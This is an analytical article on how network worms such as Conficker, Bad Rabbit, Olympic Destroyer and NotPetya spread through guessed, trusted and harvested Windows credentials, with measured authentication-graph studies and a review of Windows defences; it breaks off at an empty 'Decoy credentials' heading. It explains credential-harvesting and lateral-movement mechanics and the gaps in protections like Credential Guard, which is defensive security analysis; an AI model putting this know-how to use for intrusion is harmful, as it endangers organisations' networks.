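In a press release, Microsoft (2012) attributed 92% of Conficker infections in organisations to weak or stolen passwords and 8% to the software flaw. The security report it announced does not include this split in its analysis of how Conficker spread. The report's figures come from three weeks of data from computers that ran Microsoft's security products and whose owners had agreed to share it.

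| What Microsoft counted | Login | Exploit | Autorun | Infected before antivirus was installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All detected attacks | 60% | 20% | 6% | 15% |
| Blocked attempts, company machines, Windows XP | 88% | 12% | none | not included |
| Blocked attempts, company machines, Windows Server 2003 | 91% | 9% | none | not included |
| Blocked attempts, company machines, Windows Vista and Windows 7 | 100% | none | none | not included |
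| Blocked attempts, home machines, Windows XP | 46% | 51% | 3% | not included |

The 92% is probably an average over the company machines. For example, if two thirds of the blocked attempts on them targeted Windows XP and the rest targeted Vista and Windows 7, the exploit's share would be two thirds of 12%, or 8%. Microsoft didn't publish the numbers needed to check this.

If so, the press release reported blocked attempts as infections. That matters less than it might seem, because in most of these cases the worm had found a way in before the antivirus software stopped it. Microsoft identified a login attack by a scheduled task that Conficker created after getting in, and an exploit by something Windows did only after the exploit had worked. The figures therefore shouldn't include wrong password guesses or exploits that failed on patched machines.

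A more serious problem is that the figures probably overstate the share of attacks that used logins. People who keep their antivirus software up to date are also likely to install patches, so the sample has too few machines that were vulnerable to the exploit. On Vista, which had the flaw, a feature of Microsoft's security software blocked exploit attempts, and the researchers observed none. Conficker also left behind a task that tried to reinfect the machine at regular intervals, so one successful login may have produced several recorded attacks.

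The gap between company and home computers is better evidence than the 92% figure. On the same operating system, Windows XP, logins accounted for 88% of blocked attempts in companies and 46% at home. Most of the problems above affect both groups, so they are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Companies may have patched more of their machines, leaving fewer open to the exploit. They also have more shared folders and more accounts that work on many machines. Both explanations fit the report's finding that Conficker was the most commonly detected malware family on computers in company domains throughout 2011 but wasn't among the top ten on other computers in the last quarter of that year.

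Microsoft's login category also combined guessed passwords with the access of the logged-in user, so the data can't show which of them kept Conficker spreading. Tim Rains, a director at Microsoft, told SC Magazine that more systems were reporting attacks, but Conficker's infection rate wasn't rising at the time. By late 2012, company staff were more likely to encounter attacks from websites than from any network worm, according to eWEEK's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising*.

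### Bad Rabbit and Olympic Destroyer: collecting logins along the way

The ransomware Bad Rabbit spread by guessing logins, harvesting them and using an exploit. It appeared in October 2017 on hacked news sites, disguised as an Adobe Flash Player installer that somebody had to run. It then searched the local network. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that it carried a list of weak logins and a version of Mimikatz for taking others from memory. Talos also identified the exploit as EternalRomance, one of the two that NotPetya used, and found no evidence for early reports that it used EternalBlue. CrowdStrike's *BadRabbit MS17-010 Exploitation Part One* (2017) adds that Bad Rabbit could reuse a session that was already logged in.

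Kaspersky (2017) counted almost 200 targets, most of them in Russia. None of these analyses gives a breakdown by method, so Bad Rabbit shows that one program could combine these methods but not which worked best.

Olympic Destroyer went further in harvesting credentials. It struck during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Reporters at the stadium lost Wi-Fi, and the Games' website went down, so people couldn't print their tickets. Officials said they had restored the affected systems, none of them critical, within about 12 hours.

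Talos researchers Mercer and Rascagneres analysed samples that they linked to the attack with moderate confidence. On each machine, the malware collected passwords saved in web browsers and took logins from memory in much the way Mimikatz does. It then added these logins to the list it already carried, wrote the list into a new copy of itself, and sent that copy to the next machine. One file contained 44 accounts, which had built up as the worm spread. Talos corrected its analysis on 13 February to make clear that the attackers had not written these logins into the program.

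Suppose the worm starts on a computer in the press office and finds one login there. The copy it sends to a ticketing server carries that login, finds two more, and passes on all three. The press officer's login might work on a machine that the ticketing server can reach but the press office computer could not. Each copy of NotPetya, by contrast, tried only two accounts.

Each copy's list grew separately, however. A copy that had spread from the press office to the catering office instead would not have the ticketing server's logins unless it found them itself. This is why the researchers found samples with different sets of accounts.

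Olympic Destroyer used PsExec and WMI, the same administrative tools as NotPetya, to start itself on the next machine. Mercer and Rascagneres describe no exploit in its spread, so patching probably wouldn't have slowed it inside the network. They didn't know how the attackers had got into the first machine, and that step could have involved an exploit. It's also unclear how the worm first got the administrator rights it would have needed to read other people's logins from memory. Saved browser passwords may have helped, because a program running with the rights of the person who saved them can usually read them.

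The worm also destroyed the machines it was spreading from, which limited how long each copy could keep using its logins. It deleted backups and logs, disabled services, wiped files in shared folders and shut the computer down.

### What each kind of access needs, and where it runs out

| | Guessing | Following trust | Harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the worm needs | A weak password and a way to test guesses | A machine that accepts logins from the infected one | A useful credential left on the infected machine, and enough rights to read it |
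| When it runs out | No password on the list opens anything new | Every machine that trusts an infected one already has the worm | New machines supply no login that opens anything more |
| How owners can cut it off | Stronger passwords and limits on attempts | Removing the trust | Changing stolen passwords and keeping powerful accounts off ordinary machines |
| Crossing to another organisation | Possible wherever the worm can reach a login | Only where somebody has set up trust between them | Only where both accept the same login |

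A worm that guesses passwords from a fixed list can run out of targets, much as one that relies on an exploit can. Guessing works only on reachable accounts whose passwords are on the list, and owners can reduce their number by changing those passwords. After the Morris worm, somebody published a tool that repeated its guesses so that administrators could find the weak passwords on their own systems. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made all its users choose new passwords and checked them against the worm's lists.

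Conficker's password list was just as well known, and it still worked three years after Microsoft had patched the flaw. A software company can't choose better passwords for users the way it can send one patch to millions of machines. Organisations can require strong passwords centrally, although Batchelder and colleagues note that passwords set on individual machines need separate attention. Forgotten accounts are even harder to secure, as the MIT Statistics Center found.

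Guessing passwords is in principle the easiest way for a worm to log in to machines at another organisation, because passwords like "12345" are common everywhere. But the worm also has to reach a service that accepts passwords. Conficker guessed the passwords to shared folders, which most firewalls block from outside, so it probably did most of its guessing inside networks it had already entered.

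A login at one institution is trusted at another only if people have arranged it. In 1988 such arrangements were quite common among researchers who worked at more than one institution, and the worm could spread through a login that a physicist had set up for convenience. An owner can close such a route by deleting one line from a file, if somebody remembers the line is there.

Harvesting credentials can take a worm furthest inside one organisation, because it can supply an administrator's login however strong the password is. Each machine that Olympic Destroyer infected could give it logins for more machines, whereas Conficker carried the same list of passwords to every machine.

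A stolen login is usually much less useful outside the organisation it came from. The accounts in the Olympic Destroyer sample, for example, belonged to a domain connected with the Pyeongchang Games. Recorded Future reported that someone had also targeted a large telecommunications and IT provider before the Games, but there's no evidence that the worm used stolen logins to spread between the two. A password saved in a browser might well have opened an account at another organisation, but Olympic Destroyer could use it only through Windows administration tools, so the password would have helped only if its owner had reused it on a Windows account.

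By 2018, scripted worms had used all three kinds of access, though none of these programs combined them all. The Morris worm guessed passwords and used trust between machines, while Bad Rabbit guessed passwords and harvested credentials. A worm needs no judgement to try a list of logins on a list of machines. Even Olympic Destroyer, which changed its own file as it spread, did so by a fixed rule.

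Fixed rules also left gaps that the Morris worm couldn't make up for once Morris had released it. The worm had the scrambled passwords of every user on a machine, but it didn't pick out the accounts with administrator rights. Spafford thought it odd that at one stage the worm searched users' mail-forwarding files for the names of more machines but ignored their lists of trusted machines.

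## How far stolen credentials reach in one measured Windows network

A worm that spreads using stolen logins can reach only the machines those logins give it access to. Its reach depends on who has administrator rights on which machines and who is logged in where, and most large organisations don't have a clear picture of either. In *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019), Brian Powell of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory worked out that reach for one real Windows network. He treated an intruder with stolen logins as an infection that can pass only between particular machines.

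### The reachable set

Powell starts with an authentication graph, a map in which an arrow from machine A to machine B means that a credential found on A gives administrator access to B. A worm that uses credentials from one machine to reach the next follows these arrows. The arrows run one way, so a login left on a reception computer may give access to the file server even though nothing on the file server gives access to the reception computer.

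The reachable set is every machine a worm can get to in this way from its starting machine, in any number of steps. For a worm that spreads by logging in, the size of this set replaces N, the number of vulnerable machines in the epidemic model.

Suppose a company has five computers. The reception PC and the warehouse PC have the same local administrator password, so a password stolen from one also works on the other. A technician has administrator rights on both, as well as on the sales PC and the file server. A domain administrator has rights on all five. The table shows how many other machines a worm could reach from each starting point.

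| Starting machine | Neither logged in | Technician logged in to the warehouse PC | Domain administrator also logged in to the file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception PC | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Warehouse PC | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sales PC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File server | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Payroll server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In the last column, a worm on the reception PC uses the shared password to enter the warehouse PC, where it finds the technician's login. It uses that login to enter the file server, where it finds the domain administrator's login, which gives it access to payroll. Installing every Windows update on all five machines would not change these numbers, though it might stop the worm from getting administrator rights on the reception PC.

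Unlike N, the reachable set depends on where the worm starts and changes during the day as people log in and out. The simple epidemic model assumes that any infected machine can infect any vulnerable one, wherever the worm starts.

Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, define reachability as the fraction of machines that an attacker can get to, and calculate it in rounds:

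r(t+1) = T(r(t) + B·r(t))

The list r(t) has a 1 for each machine infected by round t and a 0 for the others. The table B gives the number of users who have access to both machines in each pair. Multiplying B by r(t) picks out every machine that shares a user with an infected one, and T reduces any number above 1 to 1. The calculation ends when a round adds no new machines.

Chen and colleagues' rule is more pessimistic than Powell's because it lets a worm on the sales PC reach the technician's other machines whenever the technician has access to the sales PC. In Powell's graph, the worm can do this only if the technician's credential can be stolen from the sales PC.

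### What Powell found

The network had 3,791 computers on record. Powell merged those that belonged to the same person or had the same connections, which left about 3,400 to 3,600, depending on which credentials the map included.

With local administrator accounts alone, a machine could reach only 2.9 others on average. Each of these accounts belongs to one computer and has administrator rights there, and sometimes on other machines too. Almost 900 machines had no connection to any other. Two machines each accepted administrator logins from 1,853 others. These logins make up about 42% of the arrows on the map, so many machines could probably reach those two and few others.

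Powell then added credential residue to the map, meaning the credentials that administrators' active sessions had left in a machine's memory or cache. Seven days of login, logoff and restart records indicated that 362 systems, about 10% of the total, had this residue. Adding it raised the number of arrows from 8,747 to 547,334, and average reach from 2.9 machines to 373 of about 3,600.

The network was more uneven than that average suggests. The 362 systems account for nearly all the new arrows, or roughly 1,500 each. An intruder who began elsewhere with only a local administrator account would seldom reach one of them. Only 35 of about 2,000 such accounts could reach any of the administrators' sessions, and together they could reach just 23 of the 362.

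Powell gives only the average for the map with sessions, but a rough calculation suggests how unevenly reach was distributed. About 10% of machines had a session, and roughly another 2% could get to one. If those 12% could each reach 3,000 others and the rest could each reach three, the average would be 363, close to Powell's 373. The real split was surely less clean, but a worm that started on one random machine would probably have stayed small most of the time and occasionally taken over much of the network.

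The most dangerous sessions were the 35 that belonged to domain administrators. Each of 149 less privileged machines held a credential that opened a machine where one of these administrators had left a login. Of the network's 1,877 workstations, 78 were among those 149 machines. An attacker who got into a random workstation with a phishing email therefore had about a 4% chance of being one step from a domain administrator's login.

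Powell warns that the numbers describe one network and that the method matters more. In the model, stealing a credential always works and nobody notices, so 373 is the reach that the access rules allowed, and a real intruder might not have got that far.

### Closing routes on the map

A map like this lets defenders test a change before making it. Powell first simulated a ban on remote login by local accounts, using the map without sessions. Two of the best-connected machines could each reach 80 others before the ban. Afterwards, one could reach 3 and the other 67.

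The ban affected the two machines differently because one gave direct access to 26 machines and reached the rest through chains of up to five steps, which the ban broke. The other gave direct access to 73. The ban removed rights that owners had given to individual accounts but left rights that came through group membership, which presumably account for most of the 67 that remained. Average reach fell from 2.9 to 1.9. Powell didn't repeat the test with sessions included, so it's unclear how much the ban would have reduced the 373 figure.

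Average reach fell to 270 when every machine used Remote Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps credentials off the machine a user logs in to remotely. The number of domain administrator sessions that left a usable credential fell from 35 to 25, and the number of machines one step away from such a session fell from 149 to 94. But the machines that benefited were mostly servers, and the risk from a phished workstation stayed at about 4%.

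### Thirty unpatched machines in a thousand

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and has patched 97% of them, as in Microsoft's NotPetya case. A worm that relies only on an exploit for the patched flaw can't spread beyond the other 30.

Suppose 10% of all the machines, patched or not, hold a credential with administrator rights across the whole network. Each of the 30 has a 90% chance of not holding one, so the chance that none of them does is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 96%, and a single such credential gives access to the other 970 machines.

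The 10% matches the share of systems with credential residue in Powell's network, but not all of those credentials had such wide rights. A stricter measure is the 78 workstations, 4.2% of the total, that were one step from a domain administrator's session. The table shows the chance of finding a powerful credential for these two shares and for a much lower one.

| Unpatched machines out of 1,000 | 10% hold a powerful credential | 4.2% hold one | 1% hold one |
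|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 72% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 3% |

The risk depends roughly on the number of unpatched machines multiplied by the share that hold a powerful credential. With 30 unpatched machines and a 10% share, the worm would find three powerful credentials on average, and it needs only one. Halving either number helps about as much as halving the other. Patching is therefore still useful against this kind of worm, because it leaves fewer machines to search for credentials, but it doesn't protect the other machines in proportion. Even with one unpatched machine left, the company has a 10% chance of losing all 1,000.

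The calculation assumes that unpatched machines are as likely as any others to hold a powerful credential, and that each machine's chance is independent of the rest. Neither is likely to be quite true. If the 30 are forgotten computers that no administrator visits, the chance that at least one holds such a credential may be close to zero. If they are old servers that need constant attention, it may be higher than 96%. The chances are not independent if, for example, all 30 machines are in one laboratory and an administrator is logged in to either all of them or none. The overall chance is then 10%, the same as for a single machine.

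The calculation also assumes that credential theft always works. If it works half the time, the effective share falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of success falls from 96% to 79%. If theft always works but the exploit compromises only 10 of the 30 unpatched machines, the chance is 65%.

The size of the outbreak depends most on how many machines a stolen credential opens. A credential that opens only 50 machines brings the total to 80 at most, unless one of those 50 holds a credential that opens more. The calculation leaves out this second round of theft and anyone who logs in after the worm arrives, so it understates the danger in those respects.

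### Heat-ray and later measurements

Ten years before Powell, the Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) mapped a much larger organisation, with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. Their paper, *Heat-ray*, used records from eight and a half days in March 2007. They called the threat an "identity snowball attack" and wrote, eight years before NotPetya, that as far as they knew nobody had yet launched one inside a large company.

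The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had used in that period. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others. They didn't say how many more, for confidentiality.

This looks far worse than Powell's network, where most machines seem to have led to few others, if any. Part of the reason is that some machines in the larger organisation gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members, and automated scripts logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. Dunagan and colleagues also used a different method, which assumed that everyone who had logged in to a machine would do so again, so a patient attacker would eventually capture all their credentials. Their threshold of a thousand machines was only about 0.5% of the organisation's total, while Powell's average of 373 was about 10% of the smaller network. Nearly every machine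 in the larger organisation led to others, but the published figures don't show how many led to most of the network.

Heat-ray is a program that suggests which rights to remove. It looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the map into separate parts, and it learns from the suggestions an administrator rejects as impractical. After one round of changes to the map, 453 of 1,000 sampled machines could still reach more than 1,000 others, and after ten rounds only 41 could. The researchers reviewed 9,000 suggestions in under three hours and accepted 1,745, following guidelines they had drawn up after talking to the organisation's administrators.

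They also tried simpler rules on the same map.

| Change | Sampled machines, out of 1,000, that could still reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Letting the most widely used powerful accounts log in to only one machine each | about 776 |
| Removing administrator rights from the 167 groups that gave the most people the most access | about 503 |
| Both of these | about 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

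The simpler rules assess each account or group separately, so they can close one route and leave another open. Heat-ray did better because it used the whole map.

Networks also differ greatly. In *D2M*, Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020) used 30 days of login records from three real networks, two from Microsoft and one from Los Alamos National Laboratory, to simulate intruders trying to reach the domain controller. They didn't know where the credentials were, so they placed them at random, using many in some simulations and few in others.

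The simulated intruders succeeded about 0.5% of the time in a network of 2,039 machines and almost 98% of the time at Los Alamos, where the average machine had about eight times as many connections. The strictest distribution of administrator credentials cut the success rate from around 80% to zero in the smallest network, which had 100 machines, but made no difference at Los Alamos. The simulation assumed that administrators log in at random, which real ones don't, and it let an intruder enter machines one level above any credential already stolen, so the percentages themselves mean little. The gap between the networks is more convincing because the researchers applied the same assumptions to all three.

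Recent figures suggest that many organisations still have this problem. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks have at least one path to the most powerful accounts and systems. This figure isn't comparable with Powell's 35 accounts out of 2,000, because the newer maps also include permissions, such as the right to add a member to an administrators' group. A human intruder could exploit these permissions, but NotPetya was not built to use them.

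SpecterOps, which sells software for making such maps and so has a reason to stress the danger, describes more extreme cases in *State of Attack Path Management* (2025). In some networks, every ordinary user was an administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed, because the users never tried to use those rights. Any employee's login would have given administrator access to all the workstations.

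### Why the spread still ends

A worm that spreads by logging in stops once it has infected every machine in its reachable set. That set may include most of a company's machines, as at Maersk, or only three. Its size depends heavily on how many credentials each machine holds and how many machines each credential gives access to.

Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014), in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, found that a small change in how many credentials computers hold can greatly change how many computers an attacker can reach. Their simple starting model has n computers, each holding d credentials drawn at random from m users. On average, a user's credential is on dn/m computers, each of which also holds d − 1 others, so one stolen credential leads to about d(d − 1)n/m new ones. Chains of theft soon die out if that number is below one, but if it is above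 one, a large share of the computers join into a single connected group. This threshold resembles the one in Kermack and McKendrick's epidemic model.

In a network of 1,000 computers and 10,000 users, a stolen credential would lead to an average of 0.6 new ones if each computer held three credentials, and two if each held five.

The researchers then tested the idea on real logins from a working day at Los Alamos, which involved nearly 10,000 computers. They limited how many credentials each computer could hold and how many computers could hold each user's credential at once. The largest connected group had 26 computers when both limits were three, and 1,476 when both were five.

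When the researchers limited only the number of credentials per computer, the largest group grew steadily as the limit rose, without a sudden jump. A few users logged in to many machines, and their accounts kept the network connected. Shrinking the largest group below a tenth of its original size would have required a limit of two credentials per computer, which the researchers thought impractical. They also had doubts about enforcing a limit on users. The danger was probably smaller than these groups suggest, because a link in the graph means only that somebody logged in, not that the login carried administrator rights.

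Splitting accounts is an easier way to change the structure. Chen and colleagues propose giving a user separate accounts for different machines, so that the user keeps the same access but a thief who steals one account gets less. If the technician in the five-machine company had one account for the PCs and another for the file server, the login on the warehouse PC would no longer give access to the server. Even with the domain administrator logged in to the file server, a worm on the reception PC could then reach two machines instead of four.

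An attacker with a stolen credential also needs a network connection to the machine it opens. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility* (2025) notes that an intruder with a valid login needs no unpatched flaw if the target accepts remote logins, but that many other connections lead only to an application that the intruder would need another exploit to break into. A map that treats all connections alike therefore exaggerates the risk.

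Logging out reduces the number of machines an attacker can reach, though not always immediately. Windows networks use two main login systems, Kerberos and NTLM. A computer keeps a user's Kerberos tickets only while the user is logged in. By default, the tickets expire after 10 hours, but the computer can renew them for up to a week. NTLM credentials often stay in memory after the user logs out, until the computer restarts, and they work until the user changes the password.

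An attacker can also wait for people to log in again, often on other machines. Dunagan and colleagues tested the case most favourable to defenders, in which every credential disappears immediately after login and nobody repeats a login. An attacker who started from a typical machine and waited for people to log in could still reach more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days. Expiring credentials therefore mostly slows a patient attacker rather than stopping one. NotPetya had much less time to wait, because it restarted each machine within an hour.

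Revoking a credential, or cancelling it so that stolen copies stop working, can be much faster than patching. Cancelling one administrator's account immediately stops a worm from using it to log in to hundreds of machines. But defenders have to know which account the worm is using, and the machines it has already infected may hold other people's logins.

The effect is also less lasting than that of a patch, which permanently protects a machine from the exploit. After the set of machines that stolen credentials can reach has shrunk, it can grow again when another administrator logs in to the wrong computer. Ngo describes networks that drift away from recommended practice in this way, through configuration mistakes and careless logins.

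Detection can end an attack before it reaches every machine it could. In one of Powell's simulations, the intruder had a 10% chance of being caught at each new machine, so the chance of having been caught was 19% after two machines and 27% after three. Long chains were therefore riskier for the intruder than short ones, and defenders could concentrate on the few machines through which most routes to a valuable target passed. In this model, catching the intruder once ends the whole attack, which makes sense for a person moving from machine to machine. But a worm runs a separate copy on every machine it infects, and finding one copy doesn't stop the others.

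Credential chaining leaves a recognisable trace. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) looked for login sequences in which someone switches to another person's credentials and then enters a machine that their own credentials could not open. They tested the method on 15 months of logins at Dropbox, the file storage company. Of 327 attacks, all but one simulated, it caught 309, with fewer than nine false alarms a day. An earlier method had produced more than 500 false alarms a day on its own test data.

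Results like these may not carry over to other networks. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026), a study for France's national cybersecurity agency, re-tested three widely cited detectors and got results very different from the published ones. In one earlier study, for example, researchers removed many innocent users from the test data, which automatically reduces false alarms. A real defender can't exclude those users without already knowing whose account the attacker has stolen. Larroche examined two public datasets, not Dropbox's records, so this particular criticism doesn't apply to Hopper.

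Speed is a bigger problem for Hopper, which was designed to catch people moving by hand, not malware that spreads by itself. A worm's logins might well trigger the same alerts, but someone would have to read them and act, and at Maersk, by Banks's account, they would have had seven minutes to do so.

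## Windows credential protections since NotPetya

A worm has to choose a machine, gain the rights to control it, and start a program there. In its 2018 overview of NotPetya, Microsoft advised defenders to concentrate on stopping worms from gaining those rights. NotPetya started itself on other machines with ordinary administration tools, and a popular response was to disable those tools, which Microsoft called a misconception. Blocking this last step is difficult because IT staff need at least one way to run programs remotely, and a worm with a valid login can use it too. Stopping worms from gaining rights would also help against human intruders, whose methods NotPetya had copied.

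This advice is less convincing for a single scripted worm. NotPetya could log in to other machines only through PsExec and WMI, so a company that had blocked both would probably have stopped it from spreading that way. But the author of the next worm could choose another tool.

Windows now has several protections that remove arrows from the authentication graph, and some of them already existed in 2017.

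### A different password on every machine

Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS) gives each machine its own local administrator password, changes it regularly, and stores a copy in the company's directory for authorised staff to look up. Where machines previously shared a password, an attacker who steals it from one can no longer use it to log in to the others.

Microsoft released LAPS as a separate download in 2016, according to Microsoft's *LAPS overview*, and built a new version into Windows with the updates of 11 April 2023. It is free, but it does nothing until an administrator sets a policy. The new version doesn't run on Windows Server 2016, according to UT Austin's *Windows Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS) Overview*, but the old one does. Later in 2023, Microsoft reported that thousands of customers were using the new version on millions of devices.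 That is a small share of all Windows computers, but many of the others are home machines that don't need it.

LAPS would have solved only a small part of the problem in the network that Powell mapped, where administrators' sessions accounted for nearly all of the average reach. The passwords that LAPS stores also need protection, because anyone who can read all of them can log in to every machine they belong to.

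### Hiding logins from the rest of Windows

Credential Guard protects the kind of login secrets that NotPetya stole from memory. It keeps them in a small environment, separated from the rest of Windows by the processor's virtualisation features. Even malware with administrator rights can't extract them, according to Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview*.

Credential Guard arrived with Windows 10 in 2015, but companies had to turn it on themselves. Microsoft turned it on by default in Windows 11 version 22H2 (2022) and Windows Server 2025, on machines that meet the hardware requirements. On the desktop, the default covers the Enterprise and Education editions, according to *4 Methods to Enable Credential Guard on Windows Devices*. That leaves out Pro, which many smaller companies use. Credential Guard stays off after an upgrade if an administrator had turned it off beforehand.

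Some companies have a practical reason to turn off Credential Guard. It stops Windows from logging people in automatically to certain older kinds of Wi-Fi and VPN connections, so they have to type their passwords.

Credential Guard also doesn't protect every credential. Microsoft's *How Credential Guard works* lists local accounts, passwords managed by other software, and the directory database on domain controllers among the exceptions. A shared local administrator password is therefore still a problem on a machine with Credential Guard, which is one reason to use LAPS as well.

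A bigger gap is that Credential Guard hides a login but doesn't stop malware from using it. While a technician is logged in, Windows has to be able to prove the technician's identity to other machines. Malware with administrator rights can act through that session and have Windows supply the proof, without obtaining the password. NotPetya could do this, so Credential Guard alone might not have stopped it wherever an administrator was still logged in.

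Adam Banks said the domain administrator had already logged off from Maersk's M.E.Doc server. If so, NotPetya would have had to use a credential left in memory. Credential Guard is designed to hide such credentials, so it might have helped more than if the administrator had still been logged on, provided it was running on that server.

Remote Credential Guard, a related feature introduced in 2016 and still optional, protects the credentials of people who use Remote Desktop to work on another computer. Their credentials stay on their own machine, which answers the other computer's requests for proof of identity. Malware on the other computer can misuse the connection while it is open, but it can't keep the credentials for later use. In Powell's simulation, using this feature everywhere cut average reach by about a quarter.

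### Separate accounts and blocked connections

Tiered administration limits which machines a login can open. Usually, one set of accounts manages workstations, another manages servers, and a third manages the domain controllers. Administrators never use a more powerful account on a less protected machine. A worm on a workstation can then find only a workstation administrator's login, which doesn't open servers. This separation works against both stolen passwords and the misuse of open sessions.

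Tiering is a way of working, so Microsoft can't turn it on with an update. Windows can block logins that break the rules, but each organisation has to write them, and its staff have to put up with using several accounts. Microsoft still lists tiered administration among the best safeguards against attacks.

Network segmentation blocks connections between machines without changing anyone's rights. Most office computers need to connect to servers but rarely to one another, so a firewall can often block remote administration between them without disrupting work. A worm that has stolen an administrator's password can't use it to get into a machine it can't connect to. Segmentation also helps against exploits, as firewalls did against WannaCry.

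The five-machine company from the previous section shows how these protections differ. The reception and warehouse PCs share a local administrator password, a technician is logged in to the warehouse PC, and a domain administrator is logged in to the file server. The table shows how many other machines a worm could reach if it had administrator rights on the machine where it started and had to copy each login before using it. A worm that started on the sales PC or the payroll server could not reach any other machine in any of these cases.

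| Protection | From reception PC | From warehouse PC | From file server | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| LAPS | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| No connections between PCs | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Tiered accounts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Credential Guard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| LAPS and tiered accounts | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| LAPS and Credential Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the rows with tiered accounts, the technician's login gives access only to PCs, and whoever works on the file server uses an account that gives access only to the two servers.

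Credential Guard looks like the best single protection, but only if the worm has to copy logins. If the worm can act through open sessions, the Credential Guard row goes back to 4, 4 and 4, and adding LAPS lowers the average only to 1.6. The rows with tiered accounts stay the same. If a company worried about a worm like NotPetya can't use both Credential Guard and tiering, tiering is probably the safer choice.

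### Passkeys and the retirement of NTLM

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Some attackers get around it with a fake login page that passes everything the victim types to the real site. Phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys prevent this. A passkey is a cryptographic key on a phone or security device that works only with the genuine site, so a fake page can't collect anything useful.

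Windows is gradually supporting passkeys in more places. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Expand passwordless access with confidence* announced passkey sign-in for computers that belong to both a company's own directory and Microsoft's cloud directory. Previously, it worked only on computers that belonged to the cloud directory alone. Many large companies have both directories, so the change matters for the kind of network that NotPetya hit.

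Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multifactor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. But more than 99% of identity attacks target passwords, including by guessing and phishing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*. Microsoft's figure therefore mainly shows that a second proof of identity keeps out people with a stolen or guessed password. It is little evidence of protection against a worm that is already inside. After an employee signs in with a passkey, the computer still has an open session and its tickets, and Windows usually doesn't require a second proof when one machine administers another.

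Retiring NTLM, the older of the two main Windows login systems, affects what a worm can find inside the network. With NTLM, a computer proves a user's identity with a stored value derived from the password, so a thief who copies that value can log in without the password. The value often outlasts the user's session, unlike a ticket from Kerberos, the newer system.

The main benefit of retiring NTLM is that a worm would find fewer usable logins from people who had already logged off. Administrators would still have their rights, however, and a Kerberos ticket normally lasts ten hours, which is plenty of time for a worm as fast as NotPetya.

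*Advancing Windows security* (Mariam Gewida, Microsoft, 2026) sets out a three-phase plan to reduce Windows' use of NTLM. Administrators first get better records of where their networks still use it. New features then let Kerberos cover cases it couldn't before, such as local accounts and computers with no connection to a domain controller. Finally, the next major release of Windows will turn off NTLM network logins by default, though administrators will be able to turn them back on.

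By late 2026 the plan was still some way from its last phase. Microsoft wrote in a September FAQ that the new Kerberos features were still in preview and that already released versions of Windows would keep supporting NTLM. In October the company extended the improved NTLM auditing to Windows Server 2019 and 2022, according to its *Overview of NTLM auditing enhancements in Windows 11, version 24H2*. Windows Forum's *Windows NTLM Hardening in 2026* (2026) reported that network NTLM was still on as of 18 November.

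Microsoft has gone further with NTLMv1, the oldest and weakest version of NTLM, and removed it from Windows 11 version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025. Some Wi-Fi and VPN logins still used credentials derived from it, however. Since 13 October 2026, those versions of Windows have by default blocked the creation of such credentials for automatic logins, according to Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025). The change applies only to machines without Credential Guard, which already blocks these credentials.

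NTLM has lasted more than thirty years largely because some old programs and devices can't use anything else, and there may be nobody who knows who is responsible for them. Some companies also keep their directories separate so that ransomware can't spread between them, and logging in across unconnected directories currently requires NTLM. Microsoft says it will make Kerberos work for these logins too.

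### Whether NotPetya's method would still work

The original NotPetya would probably not get far today, because antivirus software detects it and most machines have the 2017 patch. A new worm that stole logins in the same way would spread poorly at a company that used LAPS, Credential Guard and tiered accounts together. It could still do a lot of damage at a company where administrators used one powerful account everywhere, even if every machine ran the latest version of Windows.

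It's hard to know how many companies are in each position. Microsoft said in 2024 that 41% of its enterprise customers used multifactor authentication, ITPro reported. Several organisations have told Microsoft that they cut their use of NTLM by more than 90%, and a few have blocked it completely, but companies that volunteer these results are probably ahead of most others. None of these figures measures how many companies combine the protections.

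Measured results are even scarcer. Microsoft's *New Windows 11 features strengthen security to address evolving cyberthreat landscape* (2024) cites a reported 58% drop in security incidents from the protections that are on by default in Windows 11. That figure covers malware shields and application protection as well as credential safeguards, so it doesn't measure how much harder it has become for attacks to spread with stolen logins. Simulations on real network maps, such as Powell's, are better evidence of this, even though they involve no real attacks.

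Service accounts, which programs use to log in, are likely to remain a weak point even in well-run companies. NotPetya used them as well as people's accounts. They often have sessions open all day, and Credential Guard doesn't protect an open session from misuse. Some are also hard to fit into tiers, such as a backup system's account that needs access to every server. Windows can change some service accounts' passwords automatically, but somebody still has to work out which rights each program needs, and it's often easier to grant too many than to risk breaking the program.

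### Decoy credentials

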